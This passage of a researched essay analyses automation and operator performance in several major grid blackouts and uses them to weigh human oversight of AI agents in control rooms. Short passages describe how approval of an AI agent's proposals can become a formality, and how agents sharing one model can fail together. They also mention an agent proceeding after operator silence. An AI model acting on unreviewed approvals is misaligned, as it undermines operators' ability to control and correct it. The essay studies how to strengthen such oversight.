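Automatic load shedding operated in both countries, disconnecting pumps and then customers. It responds to low frequency, when disconnecting customers normally helps. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and their demand keeps the lines loaded, so disconnecting them tends to raise the voltage further. This eased the shortage of active power but added to the excess of reactive power that had caused it. ENTSO-E concluded that load shedding could not have stopped an overvoltage blackout, and recommended redesigning these defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

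It is less clear how many generator relays worked as their owners intended. Overvoltage protection caused some of the trips, but T&D World reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes that the owners of several plants told the panel they had no fault recordings, and some clocks were too poorly synchronised to show which trip came first. Responsibility is also disputed. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing. It has argued that conventional power stations did not provide the voltage control it had engaged them for.

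The reactors are the clearest case of too little automation. A person had to decide on each connection, and after 12:32:57 nobody could have decided fast enough. A simple relay that connected a reactor when voltage crossed a threshold would not have needed machine learning and might have helped, but it might not have been enough. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, observes that Spain relied heavily on conventional generators and static devices such as reactors, and had few devices on the network itself that adjust reactive power continuously. Reactors come in fixed blocks, so an automatic scheme that switched large blocks during an oscillation could have made the voltage swings worse.

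### South Australia, 28 September 2016

The blackout in South Australia cut off about 850,000 customers. Of the automatic devices involved, counters in the wind turbines' software did the most to cause it. Tornadoes brought down three high-voltage lines. Between 16:16:46 and 16:18:14, five faults caused six voltage dips, one of them when a line automatically reconnected while its fault was still present. Relays cleared every fault within the intended 80 to 120 milliseconds, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, which also runs the grid.

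A wind turbine has to stay connected through a brief voltage dip. When the voltage at its terminals falls below a threshold, between 80% and 90% of normal depending on the type, it suspends normal control and enters a ride-through mode until the voltage recovers. Each ride-through strains the tower and drive train and heats resistors that need time to cool. Manufacturers had therefore programmed many turbines to count how often they entered this mode, and to disconnect or stop producing if the count passed a limit within two minutes.

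Five wind farms had a limit of two voltage dips and cut their output at the third, at 16:18:08.8. Three others had a limit of five and stopped at the sixth, at 16:18:15.1. A ninth wind farm did not count dips, but its turbines cut their output to zero during a dip and recovered slowly. Together, the nine lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. Waterloo wind farm also went through six dips but kept running because its limit was ten.

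AEMO did not know that the counters existed. Before a wind farm connects, its owner submits a computer model, which AEMO uses to simulate how the farm would respond to severe faults. None of the affected wind farms' models included the counter. Testing on site would have required deliberately short-circuiting the grid several times in two minutes, so AEMO relied on recordings of natural faults. It had never received a report of turbines failing after repeated voltage dips.

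Under the single-failure rule, AEMO had prepared the grid for the sudden loss of 260 megawatts, the largest group of wind farms behind a single line. The five farms with a limit of two lost about 198 megawatts, and the other four lost about 259 megawatts. Each loss was within the margin, the second only just. But the rule failed because the second loss came about six seconds after most of the first, while AEMO's procedures allowed 30 minutes to make the grid secure again.

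Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria rushed in to fill the gap. A protection scheme on the connecting line detected that the two grids were falling out of step and disconnected it, and South Australia lost about 900 megawatts of imports at once. The gas-fired generators still running in the state stored about 3 gigajoules in their spinning mass. By the formula for the rate of frequency change, frequency would then fall at

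(0.9 GW × 50 Hz) / (2 × 3 GJ) = 7.5 Hz per second

Load shedding in South Australia starts at 49 hertz, and generators need not stay connected below 47. Frequency falling at 7.5 hertz per second drops from 49 to 47 in about 0.27 seconds. The load-shedding relays and their breakers needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to act, which left almost no time to disconnect customers before the generators could trip. AEMO doubts that the remaining generators could have carried the load even if shedding had worked fully. Afterwards it limited imports so that losing the connection would not make frequency fall faster than 3 hertz per second, which would give the relays about two-thirds of a second over the same range.

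The turbines had not malfunctioned. AGL, which ran some of the wind farms, insisted that they had worked as designed and met their licence conditions and the technical standards. AEMO agreed that the standards contained no specific requirement that would have prevented the loss. Its simulations indicate that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept producing, even if high winds had then cut wind output by another 200 megawatts.

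Owners found they could raise the limits without endangering the turbines, and the wind farms that had stopped at the third dip can now ride through at least six. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds, and all of those wind farms that were running stayed connected. AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of their turbines.

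The case fails the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The turbine manufacturers knew about the counters and AEMO knew what a simultaneous loss of wind power would do to the grid, but apparently nobody knew both. A more capable controller in the control room would not have solved this. An AI agent running studies on AEMO's models would have found that the grid was secure, as AEMO's own software did.

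### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Relays cleared the fault within 74 milliseconds, and the line returned to service about 20 seconds later. The line's protection worked as designed, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO (now NESO), but the generators caused problems.

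Small generators on local networks carry loss-of-mains protection, which is meant to shut them down if their part of the network is cut off from the main grid. Otherwise they might keep wires live that a repair crew believed to be dead. The protection relay cannot detect the lost connection directly, so it relies on measurements of the local voltage. One type detects a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, known as a vector shift. Another measures how fast the frequency is changing. On that day, a vector shift of more than 6 degrees or a frequency change of 0.125 hertz per second was probably enough to trigger some of these relays.

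The lightning strike caused a vector shift, and about 150 megawatts of small generation disconnected. National Grid ESO had expected that loss, but not the failure of two larger plants at almost the same moment. Output from Hornsea, an offshore wind farm, dropped from 799 to 62 megawatts because its turbine controllers did not sufficiently damp an electrical resonance. At Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, a steam turbine producing 244 megawatts tripped because three speed signals did not match.

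Frequency now fell fast enough to trip the second type of relay, which responded to a national shortage as if it were a local disconnection. Around 350 megawatts of small generation shut down, which deepened the shortage. As with the overvoltage relays in Spain, each trip pushed the quantity the relays measured closer to the point where others would trip.

The total loss had reached 1,481 megawatts, but National Grid ESO was holding only enough fast reserve to cover a loss of 1,000. Batteries and power stations nevertheless stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 megawatts. As frequency fell below 49 hertz, protection operated on more generators and on some customers' equipment, which nobody had seen happen before. The net effect was equal to losing about 200 megawatts of generation.

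When frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. This and the 1,240 megawatts of extra power that the control room ordered brought frequency back to 50 hertz by 16:57, and all customers had power again by 17:37. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that load shedding could be credited with saving the grid from complete collapse.

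Disconnecting customers helped the grid less than their number suggests. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that local network companies had disconnected 892 megawatts of net demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 megawatts because about 550 megawatts of small generation went offline at the same time. Some of those generators may have been on the same local circuits as the customers, so opening a breaker would have disconnected both, but Ofgem said the reasons for the loss still needed explaining.

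Malfunctions mattered more in Great Britain than in the other blackouts, because the control faults at Hornsea and Little Barford removed far more power than the small generators did. The settings of the small generators made the blackout worse but were not its only cause. Even without the 350 megawatts lost to the frequency relays, the first losses would have totaled 1,131 megawatts, more than the reserve.

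### Continental Europe, 4 November 2006

People made the first mistakes in the 2006 blackout. The *Final Report* by UCTE, the association that then coordinated Europe's system operators, describes how a routine disconnection went wrong. A shipyard on the river Ems in northern Germany had asked the system operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit line across the river so that it could move a cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, to the North Sea. E.ON Netz and the neighbouring operators, RWE and TenneT, studied the disconnection, planned for 01:00 on 5 November, found it safe and agreed to reduce power trades between Germany and the Netherlands while the line would be off.

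On 3 November the shipyard asked to start the job three hours earlier. E.ON Netz agreed provisionally but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 on the day of the job, when market rules no longer allowed them to reduce the trades. Just before the switching, its staff relied on experience instead of running the calculation, and wrongly judged that the grid would still survive the loss of any one line.

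With the river line off, the power moved to other lines. One of these joined E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's, and the relays at its two ends had different settings. E.ON Netz paid no particular attention to this, although the flow was already close to the setting at RWE's end. A fairly small increase tripped the line at around 22:10. Other lines then overloaded and tripped in turn, too fast for anyone to intervene, and the grid split into three parts.

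After the line relays had spread the failure, load shedding contained it. The western part had been importing power from the east, so its frequency dropped sharply. Relays disconnected customers, and more than 15 million households lost power. This load shedding, together with generation reserves, restored normal frequency in the west and south-east within about 20 minutes. The system operators rejoined the three parts 38 minutes after the split, and the situation was normal everywhere in less than two hours. UCTE credits the automatic measures, along with manual actions a few minutes later, with preventing a Europe-wide blackout.

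Small generators again made the disturbance worse. In the west, many on local networks tripped as frequency fell, which increased the shortage while the relays were acting to reduce it. In the north-east, where there was too much power, generators reconnected without permission and made the surplus harder to remove. Most system operators could not see what these units were doing in real time. Staff at some local network companies added to the confusion when they began reconnecting customers without asking the system operator whether the grid could supply them.

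### What went wrong with the automation

| Event | What the devices detected | What they did | Had they broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage, then low frequency | Disconnected generators, then customers | Some relays had settings outside the rules; the cause of many trips is unknown; load shedding worked as set |
| South Australia, 2016 | Repeated voltage dips, then two grids falling out of step | Cut wind power, then disconnected the line to Victoria | No; the system operator did not know about the turbine settings |
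| Great Britain, 2019 | Vector shift and fast frequency change, then low frequency | Disconnected small generators, then customers | Loss-of-mains relays and load shedding worked as set; controls at two large plants did not work properly |
| Continental Europe, 2006 | Overloaded lines, then low frequency | Split the grid, then disconnected customers | No; relays at the two ends of one line had different settings |

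A rule requiring human approval would have done little good in any of these cascades. In South Australia, someone would have had to give approval within seven seconds. In Spain, such a rule was in effect already in force for the reactors. In 2006, people at three companies had approved the decision that started the cascade, and requiring approval for load shedding might have turned a partial blackout into a continental one.

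Whether automation makes a grid safer depends partly on how the devices respond to a disturbance. Spain had plenty of automatic disconnection but lacked automatic voltage control, and the disconnections made that lack much more dangerous. The useful devices in these events counteracted the disturbance. When frequency falls, a battery that supplies power leaves less for other batteries to correct, while a generator that disconnects makes further disconnections more likely. Automatic disconnection is still necessary, because without it a disturbance could destroy equipment that takes months to replace. But its thresholds have to be well outside the range that the grid may pass through in an emergency, and somebody has to check that they are.

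### Hidden common settings

The most transferable finding is that many devices can trip together because they share a setting the system operator does not know about. If 1,000 one-megawatt generators each have a 1% chance of tripping after a given fault, and the trips are independent, the average loss is 10 megawatts, and a loss of more than 25 megawatts occurs less than once in 10,000 faults. If all 1,000 instead have the same threshold, and 1% of faults cross it, the average loss is still 10 megawatts, but about one fault in a hundred disconnects all 1,000 megawatts at once.

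The single-failure rule does not cover this because it considers only a list of physical items, such as a line or a power station, and not shared settings. An engineer who looked only at averages would not notice it either. The devices can be far apart and have different owners, like the South Australian wind farms, or be too small for anyone to monitor individually.

Equipment other than generators is also affected. When the British grid's frequency fell below 49 hertz in 2019, about 60 trains of one class shut down, and half of them could not restart until a technician came. These shutdowns caused much of the disruption to railways around London that evening, even though the power cut lasted less than an hour.

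Engineers had known about the general problem for years. ENTSO-E's *System Operations Reports* include a 2012 study of the frequencies at which solar panels in several European countries disconnect. Britain already had a programme to change the loss-of-mains settings when lightning struck in 2019, but thousands of owners had to make the change. Afterwards, National Grid ESO and the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) both called for a review of the programme's pace.

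AEMO dealt with the problem more directly. Within days of the blackout, it began to treat the loss of several wind farms as a single event the grid had to be ready for, and it restricted the farms' output until their owners raised the limits.

AI agents could have the same weakness. If many companies used agents built on one underlying model, a flaw in that model could make all the agents take the same wrong action in the same unusual conditions, and a check at any single company would not reveal the combined effect. None of these blackouts involved an AI agent, but South Australia's is a fairly close analogy because the shared behaviour was in software and was missing from the models the system operator used for testing.

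### How often this happens

We cannot tell from these four blackouts how often automatic devices fail, because they are famous failures and near-failures, chosen for what we can learn from them about causes. Ordinary successes are rarely recorded. Lightning struck the British mainland 12,370 times on 9 August 2019. Two other transmission circuits tripped that afternoon and reconnected automatically, with no wider effect. In South Australia, six line faults occurred between 10:31 and 15:49 on the day of the blackout, and each line reclosed automatically.

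Choosing different incidents might also have changed the balance between causes. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an incident that began with a broken wire and, after an unexpected drop in generation, led to overloaded lines. Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to an ENTSO-E report covered by Balkan Green Energy News, so the Spanish case is no longer unique. New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July* reports that small plants tripped and worsened another split of the European grid. The trouble with small generators therefore looks like a recurring pattern, but these cases are still not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

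Calculating an error rate for automatic devices would require counting every occasion on which a device should or should not have acted, including the many that nobody investigates. For load shedding, the count would be very small. The British scheme operated in 2019 for the first time in more than ten years.

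## What a control-room operator can catch

The usual safeguard against a device or an AI agent that might act wrongly is a control-room operator who watches it. The operator has to notice from alarms, displays and phone calls that something is wrong, then diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an operator who gets no alarm may never start looking for the fault, however skilled they are.

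Investigators reconstructed these steps almost minute by minute for two North American blackouts. Operators had more than an hour to act in the 2003 blackout and 11 minutes in the 2011 one.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), both FirstEnergy and MISO, the reliability coordinator that oversaw it, had lost track of the grid's condition well before the cascade.

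MISO's trouble started at about 12:15, when its state estimator produced a result with too large an error because the software was treating a disconnected line as in service. An analyst had corrected this by 13:00, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes to do so. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped without the model showing it, and the program failed again. At 15:09 an engineer identified that line as the likely cause, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. About 20 minutes later MISO phoned the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and learned that the line was out of service. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and the software was running fully automatically again at 16:04.

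FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14. The alarm program had stalled on one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system still collected correct measurements and sent them to MISO and to AEP, a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's operators could still switch equipment remotely. But they received no new alarms, and the system had no alarm for this failure, so the screen looked the same as it would have if nothing were wrong.

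At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a back-up server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered pages to the IT staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08, saw its processes running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

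FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines then began to touch overgrown trees. The first tripped at 15:05:41, carrying only 44% of its rated load, and the second at 15:32:03, carrying 88%. The third tripped for good at 15:41:35, at 93% of its emergency limit. Losing the first line put the grid in breach of the single-failure rule, so FirstEnergy had 30 minutes, until about 15:35, to make it secure again, but its operators did not know that the line was out.

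People outside the control room repeatedly called to report signs of trouble. At 14:32 AEP asked about a line that had tripped and reclosed, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own relay, and the operator said he had no alarms and so saw no problem. Between about 15:35 and 15:46 a nuclear plant called three times about disturbances on its equipment. The operators began to suspect a problem, but they thought it was on another company's grid. At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

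That left 24 minutes. FirstEnergy sent staff to substations but never declared an emergency or disconnected customers to relieve the lines. At 16:05:57 a fourth high-voltage line tripped, and the cascade spread too fast for anyone to stop it.

The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, before the fourth line tripped would have averted the blackout. The operators had the authority to do it, but they could disconnect few customers remotely, and no automatic scheme would do it. The amount needed also grew as more lines failed, and the task force thought that by 15:46 even a large disconnection might have been too late. Operators would have had an hour to act if they had understood the situation at 15:05, but may have had almost no time if they understood it only at 15:42.

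AEP and PJM noticed an overload at 15:35 and began to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades, which normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to take effect. The line tripped six minutes later, while staff were still checking why the cut was so large, since most are of 25 to 50 megawatts. The task force found that the cut would have done little for the overload anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

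NERC, which sets North America's reliability standards, refused in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. It blamed the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved. That seems right, provided it does not mean blaming only the operators on shift. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and it had last made a major update to its control system in 1998. The operators had learned on the job, without simulator training for emergencies. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the colleague responsible for voltage sat across the hall.

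### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

The 2011 blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. A 500-kilovolt line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped at 15:27:39. The power moved to other routes, including the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility between Arizona and San Diego. Two of IID's transformers immediately overloaded, and their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds.

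A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) found that IID's software had given a warning 44 minutes before the line tripped. Its contingency analysis showed that losing either transformer would push the other to about 139% of its normal rating, above the 127% at which the relays were set to trip. The program signalled this only by changing a colour on a page that the operator had to call up, with no sound or pop-up window, and the operator did not look at that page.

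Reading the warning might not have helped, because IID usually waited for a failure before starting generators, and its quickest turbines needed about ten minutes to reach full output. After the first two transformers tripped, a third lasted only about four minutes. It lasted that long because its relay was mistakenly set to trip at 207% of the normal rating instead of the intended 120%.

Arizona Public Service, which operated the failed line, told its neighbours and the regional reliability coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. But the voltages at its two ends were too far out of phase to reconnect it safely, and the company's operators could not see this. The coordinator's operator noticed the transformers trip but was waiting for the line to return, and the coordinator issued no orders during the event.

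San Diego now depended on five lines from the north. An automatic scheme would cut that connection if the combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, and nobody was monitoring this threshold. CAISO, California's system operator, could see that the flow was above its ordinary limit, but believed it had 30 minutes to correct this. It ordered power from generators that took 10 to 20 minutes to start. The current passed 8,000 amps at 15:37:55, and 26 seconds later the scheme separated San Diego from the north. The city and the areas still connected to it lost power within seconds.

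Disconnecting some customers would have been faster. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have shed about 240 megawatts in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. To finish in time, it would have had to start before 15:36, when the current was still around 7,400 amps. Even then, 240 megawatts might not have been enough. The inquiry equates 8,000 amps with 3,100 megawatts, so shedding 240 megawatts would have cut the current by roughly 620 amps, from about 8,700 just before the separation to about 8,080. This is only a rough proportion, but it suggests that the operators needed to disconnect more customers as well as start earlier.

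Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who had no alarms, the reliability coordinator in 2011 had too many. It had two people on shift at each of two offices to oversee 53 transmission operators. Alarms sounded together while companies phoned to report problems or ask for news, and the person who ran studies stopped to help with the calls. One company, the Western Area Power Administration, had lost its contingency analysis more than half an hour before the line tripped and had told no one. The coordinator's own software was showing problems on that company's grid, but the coordinator did not know it needed to pass them on.

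Some operators acted within the 11 minutes. Nearly six minutes after a low-voltage alarm in its area, the Western Area Power Administration ordered hydroelectric units to start, and it later had a water district switch off 80 megawatts of pumps. Low voltage is a familiar problem with known remedies, which probably made the choice easier, whereas operators had no alarm or written procedure for the approaching separation.

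### Where the minutes went

| Step | Ohio, 2003 | Arizona and Southern California, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 88 minutes from the last valid alarm to the first sign that an operator recognised the failure | Coordinator noticed the line trip promptly; IID's warning went unread for 44 minutes |
| Diagnose | 45 minutes to find the first wrong line status in MISO's model, about 50 for the second | Arizona Public Service misjudged how soon it could reconnect the line |
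| Choose | AEP and PJM still checking a request after 6 minutes, when the line tripped | No order from the coordinator in 11 minutes |
| Act | 30 to 60 minutes for a cut in trades; crews needed to disconnect most customers | 2 to 2.5 minutes to disconnect 240 megawatts; 10 to 20 minutes to start generators |

These times come from two failures, so they are not typical of control-room work. Still, the longest delays in Ohio came before anyone had chosen an action. An AI agent that watched the grid and proposed a remedy might shorten those delays. But an operator who had to approve the proposal would need to check the agent's diagnosis, which can mean repeating much of it.

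### Watching a machine that is usually right

Twenty years before the Ohio blackout, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but operators will not check the alarms closely either if they have worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. FirstEnergy's flat-lined charts are consistent with Bainbridge's account.

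Bainbridge argues more broadly that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The remaining tasks are often the hardest part of the job, and they come up when something has already gone wrong. The person taking over needs more skill than usual but has had less chance to practise. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may start overshooting again.

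Knowledge fades too when operators rarely use it. They also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to decide without that picture. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

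An operator who must approve a computer's decisions cannot check in real time that it is following its rules if it was installed because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" and suggested that a computer whose decisions people must monitor should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. An AI agent whose main advantage was speed would lose much of that advantage.

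Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it on 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and all could see gauges that were always correct. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time.

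An aid's steady reliability seems to make this worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the failures the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Neither experiment used grid operators, who have far more training and more at stake. But the simulated aids failed many times in a short session. A good control-room tool might fail once in months, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people would then be even less alert.

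FirstEnergy's operators showed a similar bias when they took the absence of alarms as evidence that AEP was wrong, although they were not following bad advice. AEP's staff did something comparable at 15:20, when they dismissed correct data from their own fault recorder as a "fluke".

Advice can also slow people down. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, since these operators trusted the aid too little to benefit from it. A control room could have both problems if some operators lose time checking the advice while others trust it and miss its errors.

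Evidence from grid control rooms is thin because the tools are new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI-based decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools in use is GridOptions, at the Dutch-German system operator TenneT. It gives control-room operators a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they choose a plan and do the switching themselves. Comparing several plans may keep people more alert than accepting or rejecting a single one, though every plan in the set could rest on the same wrong measurement. According to Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, operators might want the help because renewable energy is bringing more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and more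 information to follow. Those pressures also leave less time to check advice. The most useful figure would be how often operators reject a wrong plan. Measuring it would take either many shifts or deliberate tests in a simulator.

### Situations nobody planned for

Blackout reports leave out the ordinary successes of both operators and automatic devices. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to her own profession. Specialists in human error tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be controlled with training, procedures and automation. The paper argues that few of these controls would work unless people adapted them to circumstances.

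Studies of air traffic control describe this adaptation. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports, from observations and interviews in the UK, that controllers keep refining their sense of when to trust each tool and deal with "normal, natural troubles" every day. A follow-up, *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), recommends that organisations adopting AI agents protect this expertise and train controllers in what the agents do well and badly. Field observations like these can show how people catch problems but not what share they catch. Air traffic controllers also handle traffic all day, which gives them the constant practice that Bainbridge thought people lose when they only monitor.

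Restoration after a blackout is the best example on a grid. Operators have to reconnect lines and power stations piece by piece, and add customers in blocks small enough for the available generation. Long lines with little load push the voltage up, damaged equipment may not respond, and what still works is different every time. Companies write and rehearse restoration plans, but no plan can list every combination. Bainbridge argued that operators have to fill the gaps in procedures generally, so it is odd to train them mainly to follow instructions.

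In 2011 the companies that had failed to stop an 11-minute cascade of outages restored power to all their customers within 12 hours. IID, Arizona Public Service and the Western Area Power Administration took about six hours, Baja California 10 and San Diego 12. FERC and NERC judged the restoration generally effective, despite some delays in communication and coordination. The companies could draw power from parts of the grid that were still running, which was a big advantage over starting from nothing.

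Restoration is strong evidence for keeping people in charge of slow, unfamiliar work, but much weaker evidence on whether they can veto a bad action during a fast event. In restoration, operators can take a step, see how the grid responds and change the plan, and a pause usually does little harm beyond the delay. They also make the decisions themselves, so they have an up-to-date picture of the grid that someone only monitoring it lacks. If an AI agent took over most switching on ordinary days, operators would get less of the practice that makes them good at restoration.

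### When approval is more than a formality

An operator's approval is useful only if the operator would probably refuse a bad proposal. The operator first needs enough time between the proposal's arrival and the last moment when a different action would still work. In San Diego, that moment came at least two minutes before the separation, because disconnecting customers takes that long. The number of proposals also matters. If a proper check takes four minutes and an agent sends 20 proposals an hour, checking an hour's proposals would take 80 minutes. The operator would have to approve some without looking at them, and the agent's records would still show a human approval for each one.

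The operator also needs information that does not come from the agent or from the data the agent used. In Ohio the phone calls provided this, and for more than an hour they were more accurate than FirstEnergy's screens. But they were not always right. A tree-trimming crew that had seen a line fault named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on the one they named. An independent source helps only if operators know to investigate when it conflicts with the main display, and have a way to find out which is correct.

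Two sources can also disagree because they rest on different assumptions. FirstEnergy assumed that the line whose loss began the cascade could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency, while its neighbours used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have been 92% of FirstEnergy's limit and 112% of its neighbours' limit. When PJM phoned at 15:56 to say the line was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it. In 2011 the regional coordinator's real-time and planning models differed by a factor of two in one property of IID's transformers, which produced an error of about 16% in the transformers' calculated loading. Anyone who checked a proposal against the model that produced it would have missed the error.

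AI may make it harder for operators to check proposals independently. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool for handling control-room alarms, which could have helped the overwhelmed coordinator in 2011. But if one model ranked the alarms and also proposed the switching, a single misreading could both hide the problem and lead the model to recommend the wrong response. The operator would then see an alarm list and a proposal that agreed with each other. A few readings that bypass the software would help. Bainbridge mentions a similar suggestion, to show the main process information on directly wired displays.

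Operators' training has to include practice at refusing the agent's proposals. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that isn't possible, train on a simulator. For grids the simulator is more practical, and trainers could use it to include wrong proposals from the agent. She warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also thought the most reliable automation might need the most spending on training, since it gives people the least experience of trouble. A company that buys an agent so it can employ fewer or less experienced operators would be spending less on them when it might need to spend more on their training.

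Finally, the operator must have the authority to refuse a proposal and a workable alternative to it. FirstEnergy's operators were allowed to disconnect customers, but they had never faced a major disturbance and had few switches for doing so quickly. If a proposal arrives three minutes before a line overloads and no other plan is ready, the right to refuse is of little use. Silence should not count as approval either, because an agent that goes ahead after a minute without an answer may be acting on a proposal that a distracted operator never reviewed.

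Companies could partly check how carefully operators review an agent's proposals by using records of how long operators spend on each one and how many they reject. If an operator accepts every proposal within five seconds, the agent may be excellent, or the operator may have stopped reading. Companies can't tell which from the records alone, but they could find out by including a few deliberately wrong proposals in a simulator session.

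## How safety standards set integrity levels

Refineries, chemical plants and railways also depend on people and automatic devices to prevent accidents. Their engineers use a method to decide how dependable each safeguard must be, and it quantifies the dependability of the operator as well as the equipment. The method comes from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. A safety function detects a dangerous situation and brings the equipment to a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. IEC 61511 adapts the method to the process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and non-nuclear power stations.

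### From a hazard to a SIL

Engineers first identify a hazard and estimate how often it would arise without the safety function. They then set a tolerable frequency for the accident, which depends on how many people it could hurt and how badly. IEC 61508 does not supply that figure, so companies, regulators or whole industries must choose it. The safety function must provide whatever risk reduction the other safeguards do not, and the amount needed determines its safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares the SIL to the weight of snow a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.

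If a function has to act no more than once a year, engineers measure it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. If it has to act more often or runs continuously, they use its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 | 11 to 114 years |
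| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose a control fault at a gas-fired power station can let the water in a boiler fall so low that the tubes overheat and burst. Engineers expect this fault once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst once in 50,000 years. A low-water alarm gives the operator time to react, and the engineers assume that the operator fails to react one time in ten. If the operator doesn't react, an automatic trip cuts off the fuel.

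Hazards that get past the operator: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

PFD the trip needs: 0.00002 / 0.01 = 0.002, which is SIL 2

If the engineers cannot count on the operator, the trip has to do all the work.

PFD the trip needs: 0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002, which is SIL 3

Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may require extra sensors and valves, more frequent tests and stricter software development. If even SIL 4 would not reduce the risk enough, the company has to change the plant or add a different kind of safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve.

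### How much credit an operator gets

The 0.1 figure for the operator is a common planning assumption that covers everything from the alarm to the valve the operator closes. It applies when the alarm is clear, the operator is trained and there is enough time to respond. When there is too little time, as there was to start a generator before San Diego separated from the grid in 2011, the analysis should give the operator no credit.

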